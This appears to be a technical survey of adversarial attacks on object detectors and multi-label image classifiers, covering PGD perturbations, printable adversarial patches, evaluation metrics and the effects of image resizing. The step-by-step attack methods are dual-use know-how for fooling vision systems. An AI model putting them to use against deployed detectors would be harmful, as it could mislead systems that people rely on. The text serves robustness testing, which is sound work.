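# Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors and Multi-Label Image Classifiers on Cluttered Images of Varying Size

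## Detectors, multi-label classifiers and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image slightly altered to make a computer-vision model give a wrong output. The models here are neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that training fits to labelled photographs. According to Yuan, He and colleagues in *Adversarial Examples* (2017), Szegedy and colleagues were the first to make such images for deep neural networks and gave them their name. Most research since then concerns classifiers that give each image one label. Work on object detectors, which locate and name every object in a scene, lags behind. Winter, Martini and colleagues attribute this lag to the complexity of the task and the lack of a standard evaluation in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (2026).

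### Three kinds of output

A single-label classifier computes one score for each class, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and returns the class with the highest probability. Given a street photograph of two people, a car and a dog, it might return "car" and omit the people and the dog. An attacker who wants any error at all then only needs to make one other class score higher than "car".

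A multi-label classifier decides for each label separately whether it applies. Jacob, Xiang and Mittal (2025), in *PatchDEMUX*, write the answer as a string of c bits, one for each class, where 1 means that the class is present. There are 2^c such strings, so with 80 classes a multi-label classifier has about 10^24 possible answers, compared with 80 for a single-label classifier. The correct string for the street photograph has a 1 for person, car and dog and a 0 everywhere else, but it does not record that there are two people.

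The network produces scores, and a decision rule turns them into bits. One common rule accepts every label whose score exceeds a threshold, and another accepts the k labels with the highest scores. Suppose the scores are 0.97 for person, 0.91 for car, 0.62 for dog and 0.35 for bicycle. A threshold of 0.5 and a top-3 rule both correctly return person, car and dog. If an attack lowers the dog's score to 0.45, the threshold rule misses the dog, but the top-3 rule still returns it because bicycle scores lower. However, the top-3 rule always returns three labels, whatever the photograph contains, so an attacker who raises a wrong label into the top three also removes a correct one.

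An object detector returns a list of objects. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the output for each object as a class and four numbers for the position, height and width of a box. Many detectors add a confidence score for each class and an objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains any object. The correct list for the street photograph has four entries, two of them for people. The length of the list is not fixed in advance, so an attack can add or remove entries as well as corrupt individual ones.

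### From candidate regions to final boxes

A detector starts with far more than those four entries and narrows them down. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) describes a design that Winter and colleagues still count among the two detectors attack papers use most. Suppose the street photograph is 1000 by 600 pixels when it enters the network.

1. A convolutional network, the backbone, turns the image into a grid of about 60 by 40 positions, each with a list of numbers (features) that summarise the surrounding pixels.
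2. At every position a small network considers nine reference boxes, called anchors, in three sizes and three shapes. That makes roughly 20,000 anchors. For each one it predicts an objectness score and four corrections that shift and stretch the anchor towards a nearby object.
3. Many corrected anchors now cover the dog, and as many cover the car. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates and leaves about 2,000 candidate regions. At test time Ren and colleagues pass on the best 300.
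4. A second network takes the features inside each candidate region, brings them to a fixed size, scores every class and refines the box.
5. NMS runs again on these final detections, as *Rethinking Transformer-based Set Prediction for Object Detection* (2020) sets out, and one box per object should remain.

NMS has no learned parameters. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it too much, and repeats with the best remaining box. It measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. Two boxes of equal size have an IoU of 0.82 if one is shifted sideways by a tenth of its width, and 0.67 if it is shifted by a fifth. Ren and colleagues set the limit at 0.7 in step 3, so NMS would delete the lower-scoring box of the first pair and keep both boxes of the second. NMS cannot distinguish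 a duplicate box from a box around a neighbouring object, so it may delete a correct box if the two people in the street stand close together.

Faster R-CNN is a two-stage detector that proposes regions and then classifies them. One-stage detectors, such as the YOLO family, predict boxes and classes in a single pass. Transformer detectors, such as DETR, use attention, which lets every part of the image influence every other. They learn to output one box per object, so they don't need non-maximum suppression (NMS).

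### Perturbation budgets

An attacker adds a perturbation δ to a clean image x. Yuan and colleagues describe the task as a search for the smallest δ that changes the label. Winter and colleagues use the form that most current tests follow, in which the attacker fixes a limit ε, the perturbation budget, and looks for the δ within it that does the most damage:

maximise L(x + δ, θ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

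Here θ is the model's parameters, y is the correct answer and L is the loss, which grows as the output departs from y. For a multi-label classifier, the loss usually adds up the errors of all the yes-or-no decisions. For a detector, it typically has terms for the class, the position of the box and objectness, and an attack can succeed on any of these.

The bars around δ denote a norm, a way to measure size. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of all squared changes. A common L-infinity budget is 8/255, which means no red, green or blue value may change by more than 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

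The same L-infinity change has a larger L2 norm on a larger image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and if each moves by 8/255, the L2 norm of the perturbation is about 12. For the street photograph at 1000 by 600 pixels, which has 1.8 million values, it is about 42. An L2 budget of 3, spread evenly, allows each value to change by about two steps of 1/255 on the small image but little more than half a step on the large one. An L2 budget chosen for small images is therefore much stricter on large ones, at least for an attack that spreads its changes over the whole picture.

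Neither norm measures visibility directly. Winter and colleagues compared several attacks using LPIPS, a distance between the features a trained network computes for two images, which agrees better with human judgement. The OSFD attack had the lowest L-infinity norm in their comparison, 7 steps out of 255, and an LPIPS distance of 0.19. EBAD had a budget of 10 steps and an LPIPS distance of only 0.11. Judged by L-infinity alone, OSFD would seem harder to notice than EBAD, even though its LPIPS distance was larger. The L2 norm agreed with LPIPS more closely than L-infinity did.

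A published ε also doesn't always limit the total change to an image. In EBAD, ε limits the change in the finished image. In CAA, it limits each step of the computation, so the total can be larger. OSFD with ε set to 5 produced the change of 7 just mentioned. Testers comparing attacks should therefore measure the norm on the finished images instead of relying on ε.

### Projected gradient descent

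The standard way to find a damaging δ is projected gradient descent (PGD). *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* (2021) credits the one-step version, the fast gradient sign method, to Goodfellow and colleagues (2014) and PGD itself to Madry and colleagues (2018). For an L-infinity budget one step of PGD is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, θ, y)) )

and the attack runs as follows.

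1. Start from the clean image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Run the model and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient ∇L, which gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss.
4. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α in that direction. The sign function discards the size of the gradient and keeps only plus or minus.
5. Apply the projection Π: set any value that has moved more than ε from its original back to the limit, and keep all values between 0 and 255.
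6. Repeat from step 2.

With a budget of 8 and a step of 2, a pixel value of 120 on the dog's back can end anywhere between 112 and 128. If the gradient is always positive, the value reaches 128 after four steps and the projection keeps it there. Ten steps are enough for the value to reach one limit and move back if the gradient changes sign. For an L2 budget, the attacker divides the gradient by its L2 norm instead of taking its sign, and scales the perturbation down whenever its norm exceeds the budget.

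*Corrupting Attention* (2026) attacks the attention layers of DETR with a realistic budget of 8/255, step of 2/255 and ten iterations. The attack cuts the detector's mean average precision (mAP), the standard detector score, from 42.1 to 0.97 out of 100.

### What the attacker knows and where the change goes

PGD uses the gradient, which the attacker needs access to the model to compute. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture, parameters and training procedure. In a transfer attack, an attacker without that access computes the adversarial example on a similar model, called the surrogate, and hopes that it also fools the target. In grey-box settings, the attacker has partial information, for example the architecture but not the parameters.

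A good score on transferred adversarial images is not enough to show that a detector is robust. In the comparison in *Corrupting Attention*, images computed on surrogate models left DETR's score largely intact, but the paper's own attack reduced it almost to zero. A test that used only the transferred images would have made DETR look robust.

Instead of changing every pixel a little, an attacker may change a few pixels without limit. An adversarial patch is a small region whose contents the attacker chooses freely. Jacob and colleagues write the altered image as

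r ∘ x + (1 − r) ∘ x′

where r is a mask with the value 0 inside the patch and 1 outside it, x′ is any image at all, and ∘ multiplies pixel by pixel. Outside the patch the photograph stays as it was; inside, x′ replaces it. The budget is now the size of the region, and PGD can fill it with no limit on how far each value moves. Patches matter in practice because an attacker can print them. In the street photograph the patch could be a sticker on the car door, or a poster on a wall that touches none of the four objects.

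### Pascal VOC and MS-COCO

Most experiments on detectors and multi-label classifiers use one of two collections of photographs, Pascal VOC or MS-COCO ("Common Objects in Context"). Pascal VOC has 20 classes, and its 2007 edition has about 5,000 images for training and 5,000 for testing. The creators of MS-COCO listed 91 types of object and released labels for 80 of them. *Category-wise Attack* (2020) uses a split of the 2017 edition with 118,000 training images and 5,000 test images.

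In *Microsoft COCO*, Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) tried to avoid what they call iconic images, in which one large object sits in the centre. A search for "dog" tends to return such images, so they searched Flickr for pairs such as "dog + car" and found that the results usually contained several other categories as well. Their counts, together with the number of categories per VOC image from *A Survey on Deep Domain Adaptation and Tiny Object Detection* (2021), show how much COCO differs from ImageNet, the dataset used in most work on single-label attacks.

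| | ImageNet (classification) | Pascal VOC | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled objects per image | 1 | 2.3 | 7.7 |
| Categories per image | 1 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| Images with a single category | all | over 60% | 10% |
| Usual size in pixels | 224 × 224 after resizing or cropping | about 500 × 375 | longer side usually 640 |

The standard single-label test uses images of one size. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) resizes 1,000 ImageNet-type images from 299 by 299 pixels to 224 by 224. VOC and COCO photographs vary in orientation and proportions, and a detector has to return boxes that fit the original image. VOC is easier than COCO. Lin and colleagues trained an older type of detector on VOC, and its average precision without any attack fell from 29.6 on VOC to 16.9 on COCO.

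### What changes on a cluttered photograph

A detector makes many decisions from the same pixels. In the larger version of Faster R-CNN, each position on the grid in step 1 draws on a window of up to 228 by 228 pixels, and neighbouring windows start only 16 pixels apart. A pixel away from the border therefore lies in roughly 200 windows and can influence the scores of some 1,800 anchors, so a change that hides the dog may also disturb the car. To hide the dog, an attack has to suppress many overlapping candidates, because if it removes only the best one, NMS keeps the next best. Ren and colleagues found that many candidates were nearly interchangeable: when they switched off the objectness scores and drew 1,000 candidates per image at random, mAP on clean VOC images was 55.8, against 56.3 with the 1,000 best. A multi-label classifier has no boxes to replace a suppressed one, but all its labels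 depend on one image, so a single δ has to work for every label the attacker wants to change.

Context matters more in cluttered scenes than in images of a centred object. Lin and colleagues point out that people can identify many small or ambiguous objects only from their surroundings, and models trained on such scenes can pick up the same cues. For example, the road and the car may contribute to the score for "person", which would let an attacker change that score without altering the person. Winter and colleagues cite work in which a patch outside an object's box fooled a detector.

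Finally, software resizes the photograph before it enters the model. Faster R-CNN scales the shorter side to 600 pixels, so a VOC image of 500 by 375 becomes 800 by 600, and every pixel the network receives is a blend of original ones. An attack computed at the network input size may not work after the image is resized to its original dimensions. When Winter and colleagues ran an attack called AFOG on DETR, mAP was 13.23 on the attacked images and 66.56 after they resized those images to their original dimensions.

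## Choosing the attack goal and measuring its success

An attack on a single-label classifier has one basic outcome, a wrong class. The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), which *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) defines as the percentage of adversarial examples that the model misclassifies. Multi-label classifiers and detectors can make several kinds of error at once, and a measure that captures one kind may miss another. A tester therefore has to choose the goal of the attack before choosing the measure.

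### Goals against a multi-label classifier

*Showing Many Labels in Multi-label Classification Models* (Liu, Luo et al., 2024) lists the attack goals that earlier researchers tested and adds one. An attacker can hide one label, add one, or do both to replace a correct label with a wrong one. More drastic attacks hide every label, invert every decision, or make the classifier return as many labels as possible, which is the goal the paper adds.

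The table applies these goals to the street photograph from the previous section, whose correct labels are person, car and dog out of 80 possible labels. Precision is the share of returned labels that are correct, and recall is the share of correct labels that the classifier returns. Hamming loss is the share of all yes-or-no decisions that are wrong.

| Goal | Labels returned | Precision | Recall | Hamming loss |
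|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | person, car, dog | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Hide one label | person, car | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.013 |
| Add one label | person, car, dog, bicycle | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.013 |
| Swap a label | person, car, bicycle | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.025 |
| Hide all labels | none | undefined | 0 | 0.038 |
| Invert all labels | the 77 wrong ones | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Show all labels | all 80 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

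Recall is the right measure for attacks that hide objects, and precision is the right measure for attacks that add them. Hamming loss is a poor measure for hiding, because most labels are absent from any given photograph and the classifier still gets those right. Liu and colleagues measured a Hamming loss of 0.0146 for the classifier ML-GCN on clean COCO images, which is slightly more than one wrong decision per image. Hiding one object would add less than this ordinary error.

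The F1 score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). Micro-F1 pools the decisions for all classes before computing the score, while macro-F1 computes a score for each class and averages them. ML-GCN had a micro-F1 of 0.73 but a macro-F1 of 0.57 on NUS-WIDE, a collection of web photographs with 81 labels. An attack on a rare class affects macro-F1 more than micro-F1, because macro-F1 weights all classes equally.

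An average over many labels can also change little when an attack affects only one of them. *When Measures are Unreliable* (2023) proposes perturbations designed to escape detection by both the common multi-label measures and the human eye. If an attacker only wants to hide one class, the tester should report recall for that class separately.

### What counts as a successful multi-label attack

An attack's success rate depends on how success is defined. Liu and colleagues tested whether attacks could make a classifier return many labels at once, and counted an attack as successful if the classifier returned at least a set number of them. On COCO, they raised this threshold in steps from 2 to 80. One of their attacks, SLIDE, is a version of projected gradient descent (PGD) that changes only a small part of the image at each step. Against ML-GCN, it succeeded on 97.6% of images when the threshold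 was 33 labels, 70.2% at 65, and 10.6% at 80. The attack targeted all 80 labels each time, so only the threshold changed.

*JMA* (2024) uses a stricter rule, counting an attack as successful only if the predicted labels exactly match the attacker's target. If the target requires four labels to change and only three do, the attack counts as a failure. A second measure, bASR, gives the share of labels changed as intended, which is 75% in this example. With 80 labels, it makes sense to report both, since an attack can do serious damage without reaching its exact target.

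*TkML-AP* (2021) covers classifiers that use the top-k rule. Its untargeted attack tries to replace every correct label in the top k with a wrong one, and its targeted attack tries to fill the top k with labels the attacker chose. For an image of a person, a car and a dog with k = 3, an attack that pushed the car and the dog out of the top three but left the person would achieve neither goal.

The choice of images matters as much as the rule. For nearly all their attacks, Liu and colleagues used only images on which the classifier had every label right. Their COCO images had 1.6 labels on average, compared with 3.5 categories per image in COCO as a whole. This selection favours simple photographs, because a classifier is more likely to make at least one mistake when an image has more labels. *JMA* uses random images from COCO and NUS-WIDE, because classifiers always make some label errors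 on these datasets. Random selection is better for testing cluttered images, provided the tester also reports the error on unattacked images.

### Goals against a detector

Vellaichamy, Hull and colleagues, in *DetectorDetective*, used PGD to attack Faster R-CNN on COCO photographs and describe three failures. In a photograph of a kite, the detector found the kite before the attack and reported many objects in the empty sky afterward. In another photograph, a train kept its label, but its box moved off the train. In a third photograph, the box stayed in place, but the label changed from bear to dog.

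| Goal | What the attack does | Measure that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Vanishing | Removes boxes from real objects | Recall, AP_loc |
| Fabrication | Adds boxes where there is no object | Precision, number of false boxes |
| Mislabelling | Keeps the box and changes the class | CSR, compared with AP_loc |
| Shifted boxes | Moves or reshapes the box | mAP at strict IoU limits |
| Slower inference | Overloads non-maximum suppression (NMS) | Time per image, number of boxes entering NMS |

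Many attacks have no more specific goal than making the output as wrong as possible. Winter and colleagues call this goal "random output".

Nguyen and colleagues class slower inference as an attack on availability, because it aims to delay the answer rather than make it wrong. An attacker can do this by fabricating boxes that overlap very little. NMS compares each box it keeps with all the boxes that remain, so if it deletes none of n boxes, it makes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or about 45,000 for 300 boxes and 4.5 million for 3,000. Accuracy measures may hardly change, so a test of a real-time system also needs to measure inference time.

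### Precision, recall and mean average precision

To score a detector, a tester first matches its predicted boxes to the true ones by their overlap, IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B), the same measure that NMS uses.

A detection is a true positive (TP) if it has the right class, its IoU with a true object exceeds a limit, and no more confident detection has already matched that object. Any other detection is a false positive (FP), and a true object without a match is a false negative (FN). Then:

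precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

The IoU threshold determines which shifted boxes count as errors. If a box keeps its size and moves sideways by a fraction s of its width, its IoU with the original box is (1 − s) / (1 + s). At the common threshold of 0.5, a box that fitted perfectly before the attack can move sideways by almost a third of its width and still count as correct. A tester who cares about position needs a stricter threshold, such as 0.75.

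Average precision (AP) also takes the confidence scores into account. The tester ranks all detections of a class by confidence, computes the precision at each true positive, and averages over the N true objects, with 0 for each missed one:

AP = (1/N) · Σ precision at each true positive

Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes. Standard software also smooths the precision-recall curve, which changes the values slightly.

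Suppose the test images contain four dogs, and the detector returns four boxes labelled "dog". In order of confidence, they are correct, correct, wrong and correct. Precision at the correct boxes is 1, 1 and 0.75, so AP is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 0.69. If a fabrication attack adds two false dogs with higher confidence than all the others, precision at the correct boxes falls to 1/3, 2/4 and 3/6, and AP falls to 0.33, although the detector still finds the same three dogs. If the false dogs have lower confidence than all the others, AP stays at 0.69. A test for fabrication should therefore also count the false boxes above the confidence threshold that the application uses.

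Two papers may also use "mAP" for different quantities. Winter and colleagues use a single IoU threshold of 0.5, while Nguyen and colleagues average over several thresholds, which gives lower values because the stricter ones reject more boxes. Without an attack, DETR scored 80.3 in the test by Winter and colleagues and 42.1 in *Corrupting Attention*. Part of this gap probably comes from the different photographs and the rest from the different definitions of mAP.

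### Separating missed objects from wrong classes

A fall in mAP does not reveal whether the detector lost the objects or only their names. Winter and colleagues therefore add two measures. AP_loc is average precision with all classes merged into one, so a bear labelled "dog" still counts as found. The classification success ratio (CSR) is

CSR = (Σ TP_c) / N

where TP_c is the number of correctly located and classified objects of class c, and N is the number of all true objects. For each true object, the tester takes the most confident box that passes the IoU limit and checks its class.

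Suppose four photographs contain 10 objects, and the detector gets all of them right before the attack. After the attack, 9 objects still have a good box, but only 4 keep the right class. CSR falls from 1 to 0.4, while AP_loc falls only to 0.9 if there are no false boxes. If each photograph has at least one changed answer, counting changed images gives a success rate of 100%.

If a different attack makes the detector miss 6 of the 10 objects and leaves the other 4 detections intact, CSR is again 0.4 and the share of changed images is again 100%, but AP_loc is now also 0.4. Winter and colleagues describe CSR as independent of localisation failures, but missed objects lower it too, because N includes them. A fall in CSR is evidence of mislabelling only if AP_loc has fallen much less. A tester can also compute the share of detected objects that have the right class, which is 4 out of 9 in the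 first case and 4 out of 4 in the second.

Published success rates for detectors differ in the same way as those for multi-label classifiers:

- In EBAD, an attack succeeds if the detector gives the chosen object the attacker's label in a box with an IoU above 0.3.
- In ASC, a vanishing attack, a detection counts as correct if its IoU is above 0.5 and its confidence exceeds a limit that depends on the detector.
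- In ShiftAttack, which moves boxes, an attack succeeds if an object has no correct box but does have a misplaced one with the right label.
- *Transferable Adversarial Examples for Anchor Free Object Detection* (2021) defines the attack success rate as 1 − mAP(attacked) / mAP(clean), which is not a count of images or objects at all.

Many researchers judge a defence against adversarial patches by how accurately it finds the patch. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that the average precision of the attacked object was a better guide to how well a defence worked.

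### A common benchmark

Winter and colleagues built a benchmark to compare attacks under the same conditions on seven detectors trained on COCO: Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN, YOLOv3, YOLOX, FCOS, DETR and DINO. The test images came from VOC2007, whose 20 classes all occur in COCO. The four attacks were EBAD and CAA, which aim to mislabel objects, PhantomSponges, which fabricates objects, and OSFD, which aims to produce random output. They included no vanishing attack because no recent one had public code. They also left out patches and physical attacks because they could not compare their visibility with that of the other attacks on the same scale.

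The results for YOLOv3 show why one score is not enough. All values are percentages, and EBAD and CAA use a nominal perturbation budget of ε = 30.

| Attack on YOLOv3 | mAP | AP_loc | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8 | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| EBAD | 19.3 | 64.1 | 42.0 |
| CAA | 6.0 | 38.1 | 27.6 |
| OSFD | 6.6 | 5.2 | 25.6 |
| PhantomSponges | 63.7 | 71.6 | 76.0 |

EBAD cut CSR by 51.0% but AP_loc by only 19.5%, as expected from a mislabelling attack. It cut mAP even more, by 74.5%, partly because a wrong label counts twice in mAP, since the true class loses a detection and the wrong class gains a false one. CAA and OSFD left almost the same mAP, but AP_loc was 38.1 after CAA and 5.2 after OSFD. A quarter of the objects still had a correctly labelled box after OSFD even though AP_loc was close to zero, probably because confident false boxes lower AP_loc but don't change CSR.

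PhantomSponges did little damage by these measures, but it is designed to add objects and slow the detector down while preserving the original detections, and the benchmark did not measure inference time. Its low scores are therefore weak evidence that the attack is harmless.

The attacks had direct access only to YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN. The other four detectors were evaluated only with transfer attacks, which are a weaker test. Training on COCO and testing on VOC may also make detectors look more fragile than they are. When Winter and colleagues continued training YOLOv3 on clean VOC images, its mAP on clean test images stayed at 75.8, but its mAP under EBAD with ε = 10 rose from 22.0 to 48.7. They attribute the gain to the closer match between training and test images, but if they reused attacks computed on the original YOLOv3, the change in its parameters could also have weakened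 those attacks.

In the paper's table of AP_loc and CSR, the rows for FCOS and Mask R-CNN are identical, although the paper reports different clean mAP scores for the two detectors (78.9 for FCOS and 86.9 for Mask R-CNN). This suggests a copying error, and readers should not use either row until the researchers have corrected it.

### How visible the attacks are

Comparing the damage from different attacks is fair only if they change the images to a similar degree. As the previous section described, ε limits the total change to the image in EBAD but only the change in a single step in CAA, so two papers can report the same ε for very different amounts of change. In the benchmark, with ε = 10, the largest change to any pixel value was exactly 10 for EBAD and 43.5 on average for CAA.

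Winter and colleagues recommend LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), for which *E-LPIPS* (2019) gives the formula:

d(x, y) = Σₗ 1/(HₗWₗ) · Σᵢⱼ ‖wₗ ⊙ (x̂ᵢⱼˡ − ŷᵢⱼˡ)‖²

1. Run both images through a classification network. Winter and colleagues used AlexNet, an early and fairly small one.
2. At each layer l and each position (i, j), take the list of features and scale it to length one. This gives x̂ and ŷ.
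3. Subtract one list from the other, multiply each feature by its weight in wₗ, and add up the squares.
4. Average over the height Hₗ and width Wₗ of the layer, then add up the layers.

LPIPS gives identical images a distance of 0. Its weights come from tests in which people saw two altered versions of an image and chose the one closer to the original. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang et al., 2018) found that distances between network features matched such judgements far better than older measures did. However, LPIPS relies on a neural network, so an attacker could in principle craft a visible change with a low LPIPS distance.

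The next table sets visibility against the damage to YOLOv3, with pixel values on the scale from 0 to 255.

| Attack | L-infinity | L2 | LPIPS | mAP of YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD, ε = 10 | 10 | 4,224 | 0.11 | 22.0 |
| CAA, ε = 10 | 43.5 | 4,797 | 0.13 | 12.3 |
| OSFD | 7 | 8,256 | 0.20 | 6.6 |
| PhantomSponges | 90 | 9,746 | 0.23 | 63.7 |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 56.1 | 9,464 | 0.31 | 6.0 |
| EBAD, ε = 30 | 30 | 12,339 | 0.40 | 19.3 |
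| EBAD, ε = 50 | 50 | 20,282 | 0.62 | 18.1 |

Winter and colleagues found changes hard to see below an LPIPS of about 0.2 and noticed artefacts above 0.3, though this is their own impression, not the result of a viewer study. LPIPS also varied between images. For CAA with ε = 30, its mean was 0.31 and its standard deviation was 0.13, so it is better to check each image than to rely on the average.

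Their main argument against L-infinity is that OSFD has a lower L-infinity value than EBAD but a higher LPIPS distance (0.20 in their appendix and in the table, 0.19 in their text). This comparison is flawed because OSFD resizes images during the attack, and Winter and colleagues measured L-infinity at the size OSFD uses but L2 and LPIPS after resizing back to the original dimensions. VOC photographs are at most about 500 by 500 pixels, or 750,000 values. If none of these values changed by more than 7, the L2 norm could not exceed about 6,060, yet the mean for OSFD is 8,256. The resized images must therefore contain changes larger than 7, some of which may come from the blur that resizing alone causes. A tester can measure the effect of this blur by resizing the clean image in the same way and computing its distance from the original.

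The case against L-infinity still holds without OSFD. CAA with ε = 10 has more than four times the L-infinity norm of EBAD but nearly the same LPIPS distance. L2 does not follow LPIPS perfectly either, since PhantomSponges has a slightly larger L2 norm than CAA with ε = 30 but a smaller LPIPS distance.

Raising ε from 10 to 50 made EBAD's changes far more visible but lowered YOLOv3's mAP only from 22.0 to 18.1. The mix of errors was almost the same at both settings, with an AP_loc of 64.7 and a CSR of 42.1 at ε = 10.

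## Handling images of different sizes

Because VOC and COCO photographs are resized before a model processes them, an attacker can change either the original photograph or the resized copy. This choice affects how much damage the attack does, how much change a perturbation budget allows, and whether the attack still works after the image is saved as a file.

### From the file to the network input

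An image goes through four steps on its way to the network.

1. Software decodes the file into whole numbers from 0 to 255, three for each pixel.
2. It resizes the image by interpolation, which computes each new pixel from nearby old ones. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closest old pixel, and bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the surrounding ones.
3. If the network needs a fixed shape, the software fills the missing area with a constant colour (padding).
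4. It rescales the values, usually to the range from 0 to 1, and passes them to the network.

The table shows how a VOC photograph of 500 by 375 pixels is prepared for three detectors. The padding for YOLOv3 follows *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which pads images to keep objects' proportions. The size for DETR follows its default loader, which scales the shorter side to 800 pixels, according to *Give Me Your Attention* (2022).

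| | Photograph after resizing | Padding | Values from the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original file | 500 × 375 | none | 562,500 |
| YOLOv3, input 416 × 416 | 416 × 312 | 104 rows | 389,376 |
| Faster R-CNN, shorter side 600 | 800 × 600 | none | 1,440,000 |
| DETR, shorter side 800 | 1067 × 800 | none | 2,560,800 |

Resizing gives DETR more than four times as many values as the image file contains, but it adds no information. YOLOv3 receives fewer values than the file contains, so resizing removes some detail before detection starts.

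### Where to apply the perturbation

Let R be the resizing step, including any padding. An attack on the original photograph solves

maximise L(R(x + δ), θ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

and an attack on the resized copy solves

maximise L(R(x) + δ, θ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The attack on the original photograph needs the gradient for the original pixels, so the attacker has to differentiate through the resize. This is straightforward for the common methods, because each resized value zⱼ is a weighted sum of original values, zⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢ xᵢ. The chain rule then gives

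∂L/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼᵢ · ∂L/∂zⱼ

Suppose a pixel value in the original image contributes to two values in the resized copy that the network receives, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the loss gradients at those two values are +2 and −4, the gradient at the original value is 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 4 = 0.5. PGD therefore raises the original value, even though lowering the second resized value would increase the loss. An attack on the resized copy can raise the first value and lower the second.

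This extra freedom makes the attack on the resized copy the stricter test under an L-infinity budget. Nearest-neighbour and bilinear weights are never negative and add up to one, so

|Σᵢ wⱼᵢ δᵢ| ≤ Σᵢ wⱼᵢ |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Every perturbation that stays within ε on the original photograph also stays within ε on the resized copy. The reverse is not true, because many perturbations of an enlarged copy do not correspond to any change in the smaller original. An attack on the resized copy would therefore do at least as much damage as one on the original if both found the worst perturbation. The argument does not hold exactly for bicubic interpolation, which uses some negative weights. It also fails for L2 budgets, because enlarging an image increases the perturbation's L2 norm.

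*Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) compared attacks on images before and after enlargement in a related task, deciding whether an image belongs to none of a model's classes. The images were enlarged from 32 by 32 pixels to the 384 by 384 that the vision transformer required, so an attack on the enlarged copy could change 144 times as many values as an attack on the original. With the same L-infinity budget of 1/255, the images were harder to attack at their original size.

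Which test to run depends on what the attacker controls. Someone who uploads a photograph to a service can change only the file, so the tester should perturb the original image, before resizing. Perturbing the resized copy makes sense for a worst-case test of the network alone, or when an attacker could tamper with the data after resizing. The tester should report which version they perturbed.

An attack on the original photograph also has to survive the ordinary processing of a file. A tester can check this as follows.

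1. Give each photograph its own δ with the photograph's own height and width.
2. Use the same resizing code as the deployed system. Image libraries differ in how they implement "bilinear", for example in whether they smooth the image before shrinking it.
3. Compute the loss after resizing, pass the gradient back to the original pixels, and apply the projection there.
4. Round the result to whole numbers and save it in a lossless format such as PNG.
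5. Load the file through the normal pipeline and score the detector on that.

If the attack targets the resized copy instead, the tester should hold the padding fixed, since an attacker's photograph cannot change it.

### What resizing did to AFOG

Winter and colleagues considered AFOG for their benchmark because it is one of the few attacks computed directly on a transformer detector. AFOG resizes each image before attacking it, then uses a learned attention map to focus its changes on vulnerable regions. They ran it against DETR with full access to the model and an L-infinity limit of 30/255.

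AFOG lowered DETR's mAP from 80.3 to 13.23 at the image size used for the attack (see the first section). Resizing the images to their original dimensions raised mAP to 66.56, reversing about four fifths of the drop.

Averaging probably explains most of this. Let S be the step that shrinks the attacked copy back to the original size. If both resizing steps are linear, the change that remains in the final image is

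δ′ = [S(R(x)) − x] + S(δ)

The term in brackets is the blur that enlarging and shrinking cause without any attack. S(δ) is the perturbation after averaging over neighbouring pixels. Changes of +30, −30, +30 and −30 to four neighbouring values average to 0, while four changes of +30 average to 30. PGD moves each value according to the sign of its gradient, and neighbouring gradients often differ in sign, so much of δ can cancel. DETR's loader then enlarges the image again, but this cannot restore the lost pattern.

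Winter and colleagues concluded that AFOG's perturbations were brittle and left the attack out of their benchmark. The result doesn't show that DETR resists attacks on ordinary image files, because AFOG did not account for the final resize. An attack that differentiated through every resizing step could do more damage at the original size. The test also lacks a score for clean images enlarged and shrunk in the same way, which would show how much of the remaining 14-point drop comes from blur.

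*Corrupting Attention* reports that AFOG cuts DETR's mAP from 42.1 to 4.1 with a perturbation budget of about 8/255. This is weak evidence about attacks on image files unless the detector reloaded the attacked images at their original size.

### Converting a budget between sizes

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, give a rule for converting budgets. If d is the number of values in an image and every value may change by about ε∞, the matching budget for the Lp norm is

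εₚ = ε∞ · d^(1/p)

The L2 budget grows with the square root of d. Dividing it by √d gives the change per value when the attack spreads its changes evenly. The table shows this change for an L2 budget of 2, on pixel values from 0 to 1, and the L2 budget that matches 4/255 per value.

| Image size | Values (d) | Change per value for L2 = 2 | L2 budget matching 4/255 per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 | 1.31/255 | 6.1 |
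| 300 × 300 × 3 | 270,000 | 0.98/255 | 8.2 |
| 800 × 1333 × 3 | 3,199,200 | 0.285/255 | 28.1 |

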